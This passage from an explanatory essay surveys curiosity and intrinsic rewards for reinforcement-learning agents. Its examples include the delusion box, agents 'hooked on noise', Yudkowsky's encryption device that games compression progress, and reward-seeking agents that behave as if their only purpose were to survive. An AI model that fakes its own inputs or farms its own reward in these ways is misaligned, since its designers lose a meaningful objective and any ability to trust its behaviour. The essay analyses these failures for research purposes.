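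This result covers only an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and the conclusion is only that this agent will not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that their arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

The argument also depends on unlimited computing power. An agent with a weak predictor could program the box to show the digits of π and still be surprised by every digit.

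Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment read and rewrite their code. The reward-seeking agent now behaves like an agent whose only purpose is to survive, because the box will supply the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. It can still watch for danger, since it needs to fake only the reward and not its other observations. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it observes, so watching for danger would help it live longer but would also cause prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more cautious too, but it can't aim only to survive, because it would then learn nothing.

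Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, on the grounds that it alone behaves as designed. Their argument concerns self-deception and does not show that the agent would do anything useful for its designers, who usually want a machine to do more than learn.

### Is it wireheading if there is no reward?

The word "wireheading" comes from a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner let rats press a bar that sent current into the reward centres of their brains. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment for the reward-seeking agent, whose action raises the reward it observes. The analogy cannot be precise for the other three agents, which have no reward signal, but Hibbard accepts the box as a natural way to extend the idea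 of wireheading to them.

If wireheading includes taking control of the inputs that determine a reward, then the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents wirehead, because their utility depends entirely on their observations and they fake those observations. Whether or not we call this wireheading, the remedy is to make utility depend on something that the box cannot change.

Hibbard proposes calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world. For example, he cares about his dogs' happiness and believes they are resting in the kitchen, although he cannot see or hear them. A film of happy dogs would not change that belief, because he knows it is a film. An agent that judges outcomes by its model gains nothing from false observations, which deprive it of the information it needs to look after what it values.

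One difficulty with the proposal is that the agent has to learn its model, so the things the utility function refers to are not in the model yet when the designer writes the function. The designer can only supply descriptions, such as a person's name and photographs, and hope that the agent finds something in its model that matches them. Hibbard suggests a training period in which the agent explores to build the model before the real utility function takes over. The paper shows that this works in two small examples but does not prove it in general. Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box only because its utility function is so specialised, while designers need a remedy for agents with many different purposes.

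### When surprise is knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduces the knowledge-seeking agent, which is meant to explore its whole world without rewards from a teacher. If ξ is the probability that the agent assigned to what it has observed, the Square version has a utility of −ξ and the Shannon version has a utility of −log ξ, which is surprisal. Both look for observations that they consider improbable.

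Surprisal equals information gain if nothing in the world is random, because an agent can then fail to predict something only if it is uncertain about which world it is in. Suppose an agent is considering 16 equally probable worlds, in each of which every observation is determined. If the light is red in 4 of them, the agent gives red a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal on seeing red is 2 bits. Seeing red also rules out the other 12 worlds, which reduces the agent's uncertainty from 4 bits to 2, an information gain of 2 bits.

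In a random world, the two come apart:

expected surprisal = expected information gain + average noise

The noise is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew which world it was in. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. It gives heads a probability of 0.75, so its expected surprisal is 0.81 bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of noise and a two-headed coin has none, so the average noise is 0.5 bits and the expected information gain is the remaining 0.31 bits. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows the coin is fair and has nothing more to learn from tossing it. But the expected surprisal rises to 1 bit per toss, so the Shannon agent values tossing the coin more than before.

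The 2011 agent resists the delusion box, but Orseau acknowledged in the interview with Muehlhauser that it could become addicted to noise and stare at a detuned television forever. He said that one could well consider this a form of self-delusion.

### Rewarding the change in belief

Rewarding only information gain fixes this problem. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent whose utility is the information it gains about which world it is in. In Aslanides and colleagues' version, this gain is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus their entropy afterwards. In the coin example, the agent expects to gain 0.31 bits from the first toss and nothing from any toss after the first tail.

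Orseau and colleagues prove that this agent does not treat noise as information, that it learns the true world well enough to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The results hold for any countable collection of possible worlds, including the collection of all random worlds that a computer could simulate.

The result about traps matters because an agent that wanted to predict its future perfectly could jump into a pit where it would see the same thing whatever it did. Its predictions would soon be perfect, as in a dark room. An agent rewarded for information gain would get no reward in the pit and would give up everything it could have learned elsewhere.

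Aslanides and colleagues tested approximate versions of the three agents with AIXIjs, their open-source software. The agents lived in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid and planned six steps ahead. One tile was a dispenser that gave a reward at random, 75% of the time.

In one set of runs, the agents knew the whole maze except for the position of the dispenser. Once they found it, the only unpredictable thing left was whether it would give a reward, so the Square and Shannon agents stayed beside it. The information-gain agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, so it explored slightly more of the maze. In another set, the agents also had to learn the layout. All three explored more, but the information-gain agent explored much more than the other two. In one example run, it walked away from the dispenser and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440.

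A tile that shows random symbols can trap the surprise-seeking agents more thoroughly. An ordinary tile shows only which of its four neighbours are walls, so an observation there has at most 4 bits of surprisal on average. A symbol drawn at random from a set of 256 has 8 bits every time. The Square and Shannon agents get "hooked on noise", as Aslanides and colleagues put it, and stop exploring. The information-gain agent gains nothing by staying, because its model already treats the symbols as random.

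### The alarm that may never ring

Information gain has looked like the right reward so far, but the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, which can keep a novelty-seeking agent at its display, is a harder test. The agent can either inspect, giving up the display to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or play and keep the display. In both modes, it still hears the alarm if it rings.

Viteri and colleagues judge which of two ways of acting explores better by asking whether the records from one could stand in for the records from the other. Someone receives everything an agent has observed and must produce a record that looks as if the agent had acted the other way in the same world. They may use random numbers, but they are not told which world the agent is in. Their error is the largest gap, across all possible worlds, between the probabilities of the records they produce and those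 of the records the agent would get by actually acting the other way. The error ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent may collect records for as long as it likes.

Records from an agent that inspected pass this test. Someone could imitate an agent that played by copying the alarm observations and making up the display, because they already know the rule that produces the digits and colours.

The reverse is impossible. Suppose the agent played, and the alarm has been silent for a million steps. The alarm may never ring, or it may ring later. The agent's records are the same in both cases, but an inspection would have given opposite answers. If we guess "it will ring" with probability p, the error is p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so the larger of the two is at least 1/2. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could still ring later. In general, an agent that inspects with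 probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2.

Whether this matters depends on how much one trusts the agent's prior. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, an agent that skipped the inspection gives the alarm only a 1 in 1,025 chance of ever ringing. Averaged over the prior, its error shrinks to almost nothing. The error of 1/2 matters to someone who needs an answer that holds in every world, including improbable ones where the alarm rings very late.

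The table compares the expected surprisal and information gain, in bits, from the two choices.

| Observation | Surprisal if it inspects | Surprisal if it plays | Information if it inspects | Information if it plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First display | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First chance to ring | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Everything later | 0.5 | unlimited | 0.5 | 1.19 |
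| Total | 3 | unlimited | 2 | 2 |

An agent driven by surprisal gains nothing by inspecting, since the start-up screen is equally surprising whether or not it inspects. After that, playing earns it one extra bit of surprisal from the colour each time the display changes. The agent also finds the alarm more surprising because it did not inspect, so its ignorance increases its reward. Viteri and colleagues prove that a version of the Square reward for single observations also leads to playing, whatever the discount factor.

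Other drives also lead the agent to choose the display. Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence what it later observes. An agent with this drive favours playing because the buttons control the digit only while the display is on. In a separate example, the agent can either read an unknown bit or move at random to one of two uninformative places. It is rewarded for the entropy of its actions and their outcomes. That entropy is highest when all three outcomes are equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time.

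Information gain does better, but the totals in the table show a weakness. An agent that plays eventually collects the same 2 bits as one that inspects, so an agent that maximises total information has no preference between playing and inspecting. With any discount factor below 1, it correctly chooses to inspect, because it then gets the information sooner.

### Being paid more for learning less

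Information gain is one measure of how far the agent's beliefs move, and other measures may seem just as reasonable. The Absolute reward sums the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the worlds. The Hellinger reward sums the squared changes in the square roots of those probabilities, and the Brier reward sums the squared changes in the probabilities themselves. All three are zero for pure noise, because noise does not change the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. On the alarm machine, the Absolute and Hellinger rewards always lead to inspection, even without a discount.

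They fail in a simpler world with four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can see all four bits at once, or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The choice is permanent. These are the total rewards without a discount:

| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
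| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

The Absolute reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, each of which starts at 1/16. Seeing all four bits at once raises the true world's probability by 15/16 and lowers the other fifteen by 1/16 each, for a reward of 30/16, or 1.875. Seeing a single bit rules out half the remaining worlds, which lose a total probability of 1/2, while the other half gain 1/2, for a reward of 1. Seeing three bits one at a time therefore earns 3.

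So an agent with this reward chooses to learn less, like a taxi driver who is paid by the mile and takes the long way round. Information gain and the Brier reward do not have this problem, because their expected total over all steps depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and at the end. For the Absolute and Hellinger rewards, Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy takes the three bits, both without a discount and for all discount factors from 0.9 upwards. Anyone trying to work out the fourth bit from the resulting records can only guess, so the error is again 1/2.

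### When information gain succeeds

Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain is a reliable guide to exploration under three conditions:

- The number of possible worlds is finite, and so are the numbers of actions and observations.
- The agent's prior gives every possible world some probability above zero.
- The agent does not discount later information.

Under these conditions, if one policy's records can replace another's but not the reverse, the first policy explores strictly better and has a higher expected total. If some policy's records can replace those of every other policy, then the policies with the highest expected total are exactly the ones whose records can do this. The same holds for the Brier reward.

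The proof shows why the alarm is different. If the least probable world has probability a, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in any one world. With 16 equally probable worlds, for example, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in each. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds, whose probabilities shrink towards zero. No world is the least probable, so the average error can approach zero while the error in some world stays at 1/2.

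Some infinite collections of worlds are also safe, if they include their limiting worlds. As the alarm's ringing time gets later, the worlds become harder to distinguish from one in which the inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does. The alarm example excludes that limiting world. If it were included with a positive probability, the agent could no longer work out from a long silence what the inspection would have indicated, and an agent maximising total information would have a reason to inspect.

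The condition on discounting also matters. Suppose an agent must choose between learning three bits now and waiting three steps to learn those three plus a fourth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four bits are worth 4 × 0.729 = 2.9 now, so the agent chooses the three bits. The impatience that helped with the alarm makes the agent explore less here, so no single discount factor is right for both cases.

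No reward can help if the world prevents complete exploration. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two unknown bits, where reading either one makes the other permanently unreadable. Whatever the agent does, its records will have an error of at least 1/4 for one of the bits.

They also construct a score that rises with every improvement in exploration, even when there are infinitely many worlds. It adds up the errors for a long list of alternative records, but no general algorithm can calculate it. In a small test with four or eight worlds, a simplified version led to lower errors than the Brier reward in 18 of 22 cases. An earlier test had found no such cases, and they do not claim that their score is better in practice.

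### The price of trying everything

An agent that explores everything will also explore what is dangerous. The theorem about traps shows that the information-gain agent avoids places it expects to be traps, but it gives less assurance about places the agent is unsure of.

Suppose a door is equally likely to lead to a blank room with no way out or to a harmless cupboard. Going through it will give the agent 1 bit of information, and the agent can learn 10 more bits elsewhere. If it goes through the door first, it can expect to learn 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits. If it leaves the door until last, it can expect to learn all 11. A patient agent therefore learns everything else first and then goes through the door, since being trapped would no longer stop it from learning anything. It might stay away forever only if the world never ran out of things to learn.

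A common standard of success creates a similar problem for agents that seek ordinary rewards. A policy is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every world it might face, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its position at the time. Aslanides and colleagues use a weaker version, in which the gap between the two only has to shrink to zero on average over time. AIXI does not meet this standard because it can stop exploring too soon. If it starts out 99% sure that the squares around it are traps, it never moves, and so never finds out that they are safe. BayesExp, a modified AIXI, does meet the weaker standard. It explores for a while, as an information-gain agent would, whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time.

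An agent whose policy is asymptotically optimal in every world that a computer could simulate, including random ones, will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. This holds as long as the agent's real world never offers it a future of almost perfect rewards.

To see why, suppose a button destroys the agent. However long the agent has avoided it, its experience so far also fits another possible world, where pressing the button from now on brings the maximum reward forever. The policy must succeed in that world too, and it would fail there if it ever gave up the button for good. So however much time has passed, the agent must still try the button at some later time, and in the real world the first try destroys it. The agent escapes only if it loses the ability to press the button, which is what "incapacitated" means here. The assumption about rewards is necessary because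 an agent that already receives close to the maximum has almost nothing to gain from the button.

Trying the button less and less often does not avoid the problem. If the agent presses the button with probability 1/t at each step t, starting from step 2, the chance that it has not pressed it by step T is 1/T, or one in a million after a million steps. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the agent has a 50% chance of never pressing the button. But then it also has a 50% chance of missing the reward in the world where the button is good, so it no longer meets the standard.

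Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this result by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. That assumption is reasonable for a video game that restarts after every death, but not for a machine that can break. The alternative is to accept a weaker guarantee. An agent can leave the exploring to a mentor, such as a human operator, and hand over control more often when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. Its performance will eventually be at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. It has no guarantee of finding anything better than what the mentor would have found, but it does not have to try every action to learn what each one does.

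## Agents paid for learning, and puzzles made to be solved

To calculate its information gain exactly, an agent needs a probability for every world it might be in, and most trained networks cannot compute these probabilities. Learning progress and compression progress are more practical rewards because they require only a model whose predictions improve.

### What each reward counts

An agent's total reward for learning progress on any one object is its first prediction error minus its last, so the total can't exceed the first error. In the room with the lamp, the lock and the coin, the squared error starts at 0.25 for all three. It falls to zero on the lamp and the lock, so the agent's total reward is 0.25 for each. The error on the coin ends at 0.25, so the total reward there is zero.

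Compression progress counts the bits an agent saves by finding a shorter description of its whole history. Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 turns of the lock at 1 bit each. Once it discovers the cycle, it can replace the record with the eight-turn pattern and an instruction to repeat it. If that takes 58 bits, the reward is 942 bits. The agent earns nothing from a record of 1,000 coin flips, because it can't shorten it. It earns little from a record of 1,000 lit lamps, which had a short description almost from the start. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery. His example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that shortens every record of a falling apple.

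Learning progress rewards pure memorising, but compression progress does not. Suppose a model sees a picture of 200 random black or white pixels and memorises it. The picture's surprisal falls from 200 bits to zero, so learning progress is 200 bits, even if the picture never appears again. Compression progress is zero, because the model's own description has grown by 200 bits. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) describe pure memorising as an exchange in which every bit saved on the data adds a bit to the model.

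### Accidental progress on noise

An agent rewarded for learning progress should in theory get no lasting reward from noise, but in practice this depends on how it measures progress. *Curiosity-Critic* tested a simple measure in its grid of learnable and random patterns. After each visit, the model took one training step on the picture it had just seen, and the reward was how much that step reduced the model's error on the same picture.

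The table shows the model's average error on the learnable patterns after 35,000 moves. An untrained model has an error of about 7.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network, given the position | 2.22 |
| Error minus a learned baseline | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

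One-step progress did far better than prediction error but worse than moving at random. A single training step could greatly reduce the error on any cell, including the noisy ones. For example, suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, the pixel turns out white (1), and the training step moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The error falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If the pixel is black (0) on the next visit, the error starts at 0.55 and falls to 0.495. Each step reduces the error by a tenth, but the model gets no better at predicting the pixel.

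If every training step moves the prediction by the same fraction of the prediction error, one-step progress is that fraction of the error, and noise keeps producing it. The agent that counted coin flips avoided this because each new flip moved its prediction less than the last. Real networks are less regular than this, and their progress can be negative. But the experiment set negative rewards to zero, so chance losses never cancelled chance gains. In the last 5,000 moves, the agent spent 32.2% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 42.6% for random moves.

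Random movement worked unusually well here because the grid had no walls and the agent started next to the learnable half. It would probably do much worse in a maze.

The learned baseline is derived from how much each training step improves the model on everything the agent has seen so far. Suppose the agent visits one pattern three times, when the model's error is 8, 5 and 2, and the error ends at 1. The first step improves one remembered visit by 3, the second improves two by 3 each, and the third improves three by 1 each, for a total of 12. Subtracting the final error from the error at each visit gives the same total, 7 + 4 + 1 = 12. The agent can therefore use the model's current error minus its final error as the reward, without rechecking its whole history.

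The agent doesn't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic learns from the errors that remain after each training step, averaging them over many visits and generalising between cells in the same row or column. Its task is easier than the model's because it only has to learn how hard each picture is to predict. By step 400, its estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true noise level. The agent ended up spending 70.9% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 95.3% for an agent given the true noise level.

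However, time spent in the learnable half does not fully explain the results. A simpler critic, which kept a separate average for each cell, reached an error of 1.91 although its agent spent only 32.0% of the last 5,000 moves there. The learned baseline, like subtracting the expected noise, can also treat unlearned patterns as noise. For about the first 500 steps, the critic's estimate rose on the learnable cells too. The estimate recovered in this small grid, but the method has not been tested in a larger world.

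### Learning Progress Monitoring

One way to avoid accidental progress is to judge the model only on observations it has not yet trained on. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, do this with two networks in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The agent records the logarithm of its squared error.
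2. At regular intervals, the dynamics model trains on the agent's stored experience.
3. At the same time, an error model trains on the recorded errors, so that it can predict how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would have made in a given situation.
4. The reward is the error model's prediction minus the logarithm of the error that the current version makes.

If the previous version would have had an error of 8 and the current one has an error of 4, the reward is ln 8 − ln 4 = 0.69. When a television shows noise, both versions predict equally badly, so the reward averages zero.

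Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of that gain. The proof assumes the noise follows a bell curve of constant width. It gives only a lower limit on the reward, so a larger reward need not mean the agent has learned more.

In the handwritten-digit test that Pathak and colleagues used for disagreement between models, the reward fell to zero for both the predictable and the random digit after about 150 steps. The method that subtracts expected noise took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then it gave the two digits different rewards.

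The next test was a 3D maze with 2,176 positions and no task reward. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring reached about 1,269 positions, and a method that rewards states far in time from those already visited in the episode reached 1,276. Learning Progress Monitoring did best when a wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing idle brought up a random photograph (1,340).

A third test used MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered.

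| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Novelty within an episode (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Novelty within an episode (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in features the agent affects | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced the performance of Learning Progress Monitoring the least, but four other methods beat it when there was no noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 points.

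With task rewards added, the agent had the best results on four of six Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, an idle action that showed random photographs lowered its score by only 3.9%, while the method that did best without this noise lost its entire score. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it began scoring within 20 million steps, while its rivals needed at least 40 million. Its learning reward faded as it ran out of things to learn, then jumped when it entered a new part of the game. This recovery matters because Achiam and Sastry's learning-progress bonus faded to zero too early in their own MountainCar test. But the reward could recover only because the agent found somewhere new while the reward was low.

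### Measuring progress without training

Both methods must keep retraining a network to find out whether it has improved. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, use a model already trained on many similar environments. It adapts to a new one by reading the agent's record so far, much as a language model adapts to examples in its prompt. To measure how much the model learned from an observation, they remove that observation from the record and check how much worse the model predicts everything that came later.

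This reward is not quite information gain. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that on average it equals

information gain + link to the next observation − what later observations would have taught anyway

The last term shrinks as the record gets longer, but the middle one does not. For example, a television might have 100 random pixels and show each picture for two steps. Seeing a picture the first time makes the second showing predictable, which saves 100 bits. The agent earns another 100 bits with every new picture, even though it has learned nothing about how the television works. They also prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of this model's predictions can match the expected information gain in every environment.

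The middle term disappears when each result depends only on the agent's action and on fixed hidden facts, as in a series of independent experiments. The true information gain is then at least the learning progress measured on later observations and at most the progress measured on the observation itself. For the first coin flip in the room, progress measured on the flip itself is 0.42 bits, while the information gain is 0.28 bits.

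They tested both versions of the progress reward on three such problems. One was the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, in which the agent guesses a sequence of colours and learns how many it got right. Without noise, an agent rewarded for surprisal did as well as one trained directly to find the code. In a noisy version, the game secretly replaced one colour in the agent's guesses with random ones. The surprisal agent did worse than random guessing, while both progress rewards still worked well. The other two problems gave similar results with noise.

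The method depends on how well the fixed model predicts. The model was trained on records of random actions, but a curious agent collects very different data.

### A machine that hides zeros

The difficulty so far has been data that contain nothing to learn. An agent that can build things can also make data with patterns that it can learn but that aren't worth knowing.

At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed gains in compression as the goal for an advanced AI, expecting it to do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, replied from the audience that such an AI would instead build a device that encrypts regular data and then reveals the key. With a key of 128 bits and a stream of a million bits, it could work like this:

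1. The device picks a random key and hides it from the agent.
2. It encrypts a million zeros and shows the agent the result, which looks like a million coin flips.
3. The agent finds no pattern and stores all 1,000,000 bits.
4. The device reveals the key. The agent replaces the stored stream with the key and an instruction to encrypt a million zeros.
5. The agent has saved 1,000,000 − 128 = 999,872 bits, and the device picks a new key.

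The encryption program also takes up space, but the agent has to store it only once.

Hardly any other activity could bring the agent more reward. An agent that starts by storing its observations uncompressed can never save more bits than it receives, and the device lets it save 99.99% of them. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. At that rate each round takes ten seconds, and an agent that spent those ten seconds on science could save at most 128 bits more.

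The remedies for noise do not help, because the stream is not noise. The agent finds a much shorter description of its history, and its reward signal works as designed. The device still counts as wireheading, since the agent controls its own inputs. A reward for information gain would be much less vulnerable. It would be at most 128 bits per round, because the key is the only thing to learn.

This is still a thought experiment. The networks in the experiments above could not use a revealed key unless they had first learned to decrypt.

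### When computing time has a price

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a version by Steve Rayhawk that uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. A seed of n bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, so a 20-bit seed produces 1,048,576 bits, and each extra bit in the seed doubles the sequence's length. The agent first stores the whole sequence, but after reading the seed it needs to store only about n bits.

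Looks points out that the size of the reward depends on how the agent measures the complexity of a description. The table shows his reasoning applied to the 128-bit key, leaving out the small fixed amount that the programs add.

| How the agent measures cost | Before the key (bits) | After the key (bits) | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, with limited computing time | 1,000,000 | 128 | 999,872 |
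| Length, with free computing time | about 128 | 128 | about 0 |
| Length plus a charge for time | about 263 | about 148 | about 115 |

If computing time is ignored, the agent can compress the stream without the device revealing the key. It can store roughly the first 128 bits of the stream, with an instruction to try every key until one produces those bits and then use that key to generate the rest. This description is about as short as one that contains the key, so revealing the key saves almost no space.

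The last row uses Schmidhuber's speed prior, which adds one bit for each doubling of computing time. Trying 2¹²⁸ keys at about 128 steps each takes 2¹³⁵ steps, which adds 135 bits. Producing the stream from a known key takes about 2²⁰ steps, which adds 20 bits, so the key is worth about 115 bits. In Rayhawk's version, the sequence is so long that writing it out takes almost as long as searching for the seed. The reward for an n-bit seed is then only log₂ n bits, or 4.3 bits for a 20-bit seed.

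Real agents are in the first row. A computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, so the agent has to store the full stream and wait for the key. As Looks concludes, the exploit fails for agents with unlimited time, but Schmidhuber designed the drive for agents with limited computation.

### Paying only for what matters

Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. An agent would earn a reward for compressing images of faces or the knowledge in books, but not the output of a random number generator. He thinks people work this way too. In his view, even music and mathematics grow out of bodily experience, which makes them worth compressing.

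This would stop the device as Yudkowsky described it, but Looks admits that the result is less elegant. It also loses much of the drive's appeal, because a designer now has to decide in advance which data matter. The agent would get no reward for finding a pattern in data that nobody had thought important, although finding such patterns is a large part of science.

The weights would also have to depend on more than the type of data. A generator could turn each seed into thousands of pictures of imaginary faces. The agent would first store their random details, then save most of those bits when it saw the seed. To avoid rewarding this, the weights would have to distinguish pictures generated to be compressed from those of faces worth knowing.

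Schmidhuber's 2008 paper, written before the exchange at the summit, suggests another answer. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve externally set problems, and that curiosity is there to help. A large enough task reward would keep an agent away from the device. But in the usual formula, each round on the device adds 999,872β to the agent's reward, where β is the weight of the intrinsic reward, and a longer stream adds more, so the designer would have to cap the intrinsic reward or let it fade out over time.

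### Predicting the next breakthrough

More recently, Herrmann and Schmidhuber have addressed a different weakness of progress rewards, that an agent can calculate them only after doing the work. They argue that an agent choosing what to study needs to predict future progress, and ask whether past progress is a good guide.

They imagine an agent that searches for ever shorter descriptions of a fixed set of data. The length of the best description stays level for a while, then drops when the agent finds a new pattern. The chance of another drop depends mostly on the stagnation length, which is the number of bits of model complexity the agent has searched through since the last drop, and hardly at all on the size and number of earlier drops. Each further bit roughly halves that chance, so after ten bits it is about a thousandth of what it was.

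The expected progress also depends on how the data are assumed to be generated. They could be like letters typed at random, or they could be the output of a program typed at random. Suppose the current description could still shrink by up to 100 bits. Under the second assumption, further shrinkage is about 99 times as likely as under the first and saves about 50 bits instead of 2, so the expected progress is about 2,500 times as large. Under the speed prior, the expected progress is almost zero, because this prior assigns very low probability to any pattern still undiscovered. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer supported the general trends.

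This theory does not protect an agent against the encryption device, because it concerns a fixed set of data and the device keeps producing more. An agent that chose its activities by how recently each had led to a breakthrough would return to the device every time, since the last key would have appeared only seconds before.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber anticipate the complaint that they ignore what the data are about. They reply that an agent would learn from experience what to expect from different kinds of data, for example that progress continues steadily on a mathematical proof but soon stops on noise. This resembles Looks's weighting, except that the agent learns it. But the agent would be learning which data it can compress. The device's streams are as compressible as data can be, so only a judgement about importance would give them a low value.

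### Endless easy tasks

An agent rewarded for learning progress can waste its time even without a cipher to solve. Suppose a robot that chooses its own tasks learns to put one block in a box, then two blocks, then a red block followed by a blue one. Each variation is new enough to bring a little progress, and the variations never run out. With a logarithmic reward like the one in Learning Progress Monitoring, halving a tiny error gives the same reward as halving a large one, so refining a trivial skill can be as rewarding as learning a new one.

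The usual tests of curiosity would not reveal this problem, because anything learnable counts as worth learning in them. In *Curiosity-Critic*, for example, the learnable half of the grid contains 450 meaningless pixel patterns, and an agent succeeds by memorising them.

OMNI (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and a successor (Faldor and colleagues, 2024) add a judgement about which tasks are interesting. They use a language model to make it, on the grounds that a model trained on large amounts of human writing has learned what people consider new and worthwhile. In effect, the language model supplies the weights that Looks wanted, so a designer no longer has to write them by hand, and it would presumably also rate the encryption device as uninteresting.

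Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice but doubt how far it will generalise. An artificial agent may not learn from the same things as a person, since the two know different things and learn in different ways. Current language models also have no special insight into what they themselves could still learn to compress. It is unclear, too, how well a language model could distinguish a promising direction from a dead end in fields that people have not yet explored.

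## Agents paid for beating their own expectations

People soon get used to a new car or a higher salary, and the pleasure fades. An agent with the same tendency might escape many of the traps described so far. If every pleasure fades, no single button can keep the agent pressing it forever, whether it produces noise, easy puzzles or the agent's own reward. The designer would not have to foresee which button might trap the agent.

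Psychology does not settle whether fading has this effect. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out that two standard frameworks make opposite predictions. Both apply to a button that gives pleasure, but reinforcement theory predicts that repeating a rewarding stimulus makes an animal do more of whatever produced it, while habituation theory predicts that repeating a stimulus weakens the response.

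### The case for pleasures that fade

Millidge, who helped trace the origin of the curiosity term in expected free energy, argues for habituation in the essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*. People's happiness tends to return to a stable level after good and bad events, which is called the hedonic treadmill. Hunger follows a similar loop, in which an animal looks for food, eats and stops looking. Millidge expects such loops to make AI agents safer, because an agent that can fully satisfy a goal has less reason to seek power to pursue it further.

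Fairly simple circuits, mostly in the brain's hypothalamus, control how important food or salt is to an animal, and behaviour changes as soon as they raise or lower that importance. Animals that lack salt for the first time suddenly seek out salty water they used to dislike. An ordinary reinforcement learner would need retraining after such a change in its rewards.

Millidge proposes learning a separate value for each kind of reward and adding the values up with adjustable weights. Suppose the left path has a value of 4 for food and 1 for water, and the right path has 1 for food and 3 for water. A hungry agent that weights food at 1 and water at 0.5 scores the left path at 4.5 and the right at 2.5. If it becomes thirsty and the weights swap, the scores are 3 and 3.5, so it turns right without any new training. People could also lower the weight on a goal that had gone wrong.

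This works only if the agent does not change the weights. Millidge describes the loops in a footnote as one of the brain's main defences against wireheading, though only a partly successful one, and admits that many people would probably remove their own loops if they could, to enjoy pleasure without building up tolerance.

### A fading button is still the best button

Even an agent that cannot touch its loops may stay at the button. Let x be the raw reward at each step, and let b be a baseline that follows it. The agent's felt reward is x − b, where "felt" is only a label and implies nothing about experience. After each step, the baseline moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received:

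new b = b + α(x − b)

If α is 0.1, the baseline starts at 0, and a button gives 1 point per press, the felt reward is 1 on the first press, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. By the fiftieth press it is below 0.006.

Suppose a useful job gives 0.6 points per step. The agent's felt reward at the button is almost zero, but its baseline is now 1, so its first step in the job would give a felt reward of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The felt reward would climb back to zero as the baseline fell, without ever becoming positive. An agent that compares the two futures therefore stays at the button, much as an addict may keep taking a drug mainly to avoid withdrawal.

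The general result follows from adding up the baselines. Let X be the discounted total of the raw rewards, B the discounted total of the baselines, and b₀ the first baseline. Every later baseline is (1 − α) times the one before plus α times the reward before, and it comes one step later, which multiplies it by the discount factor γ. So

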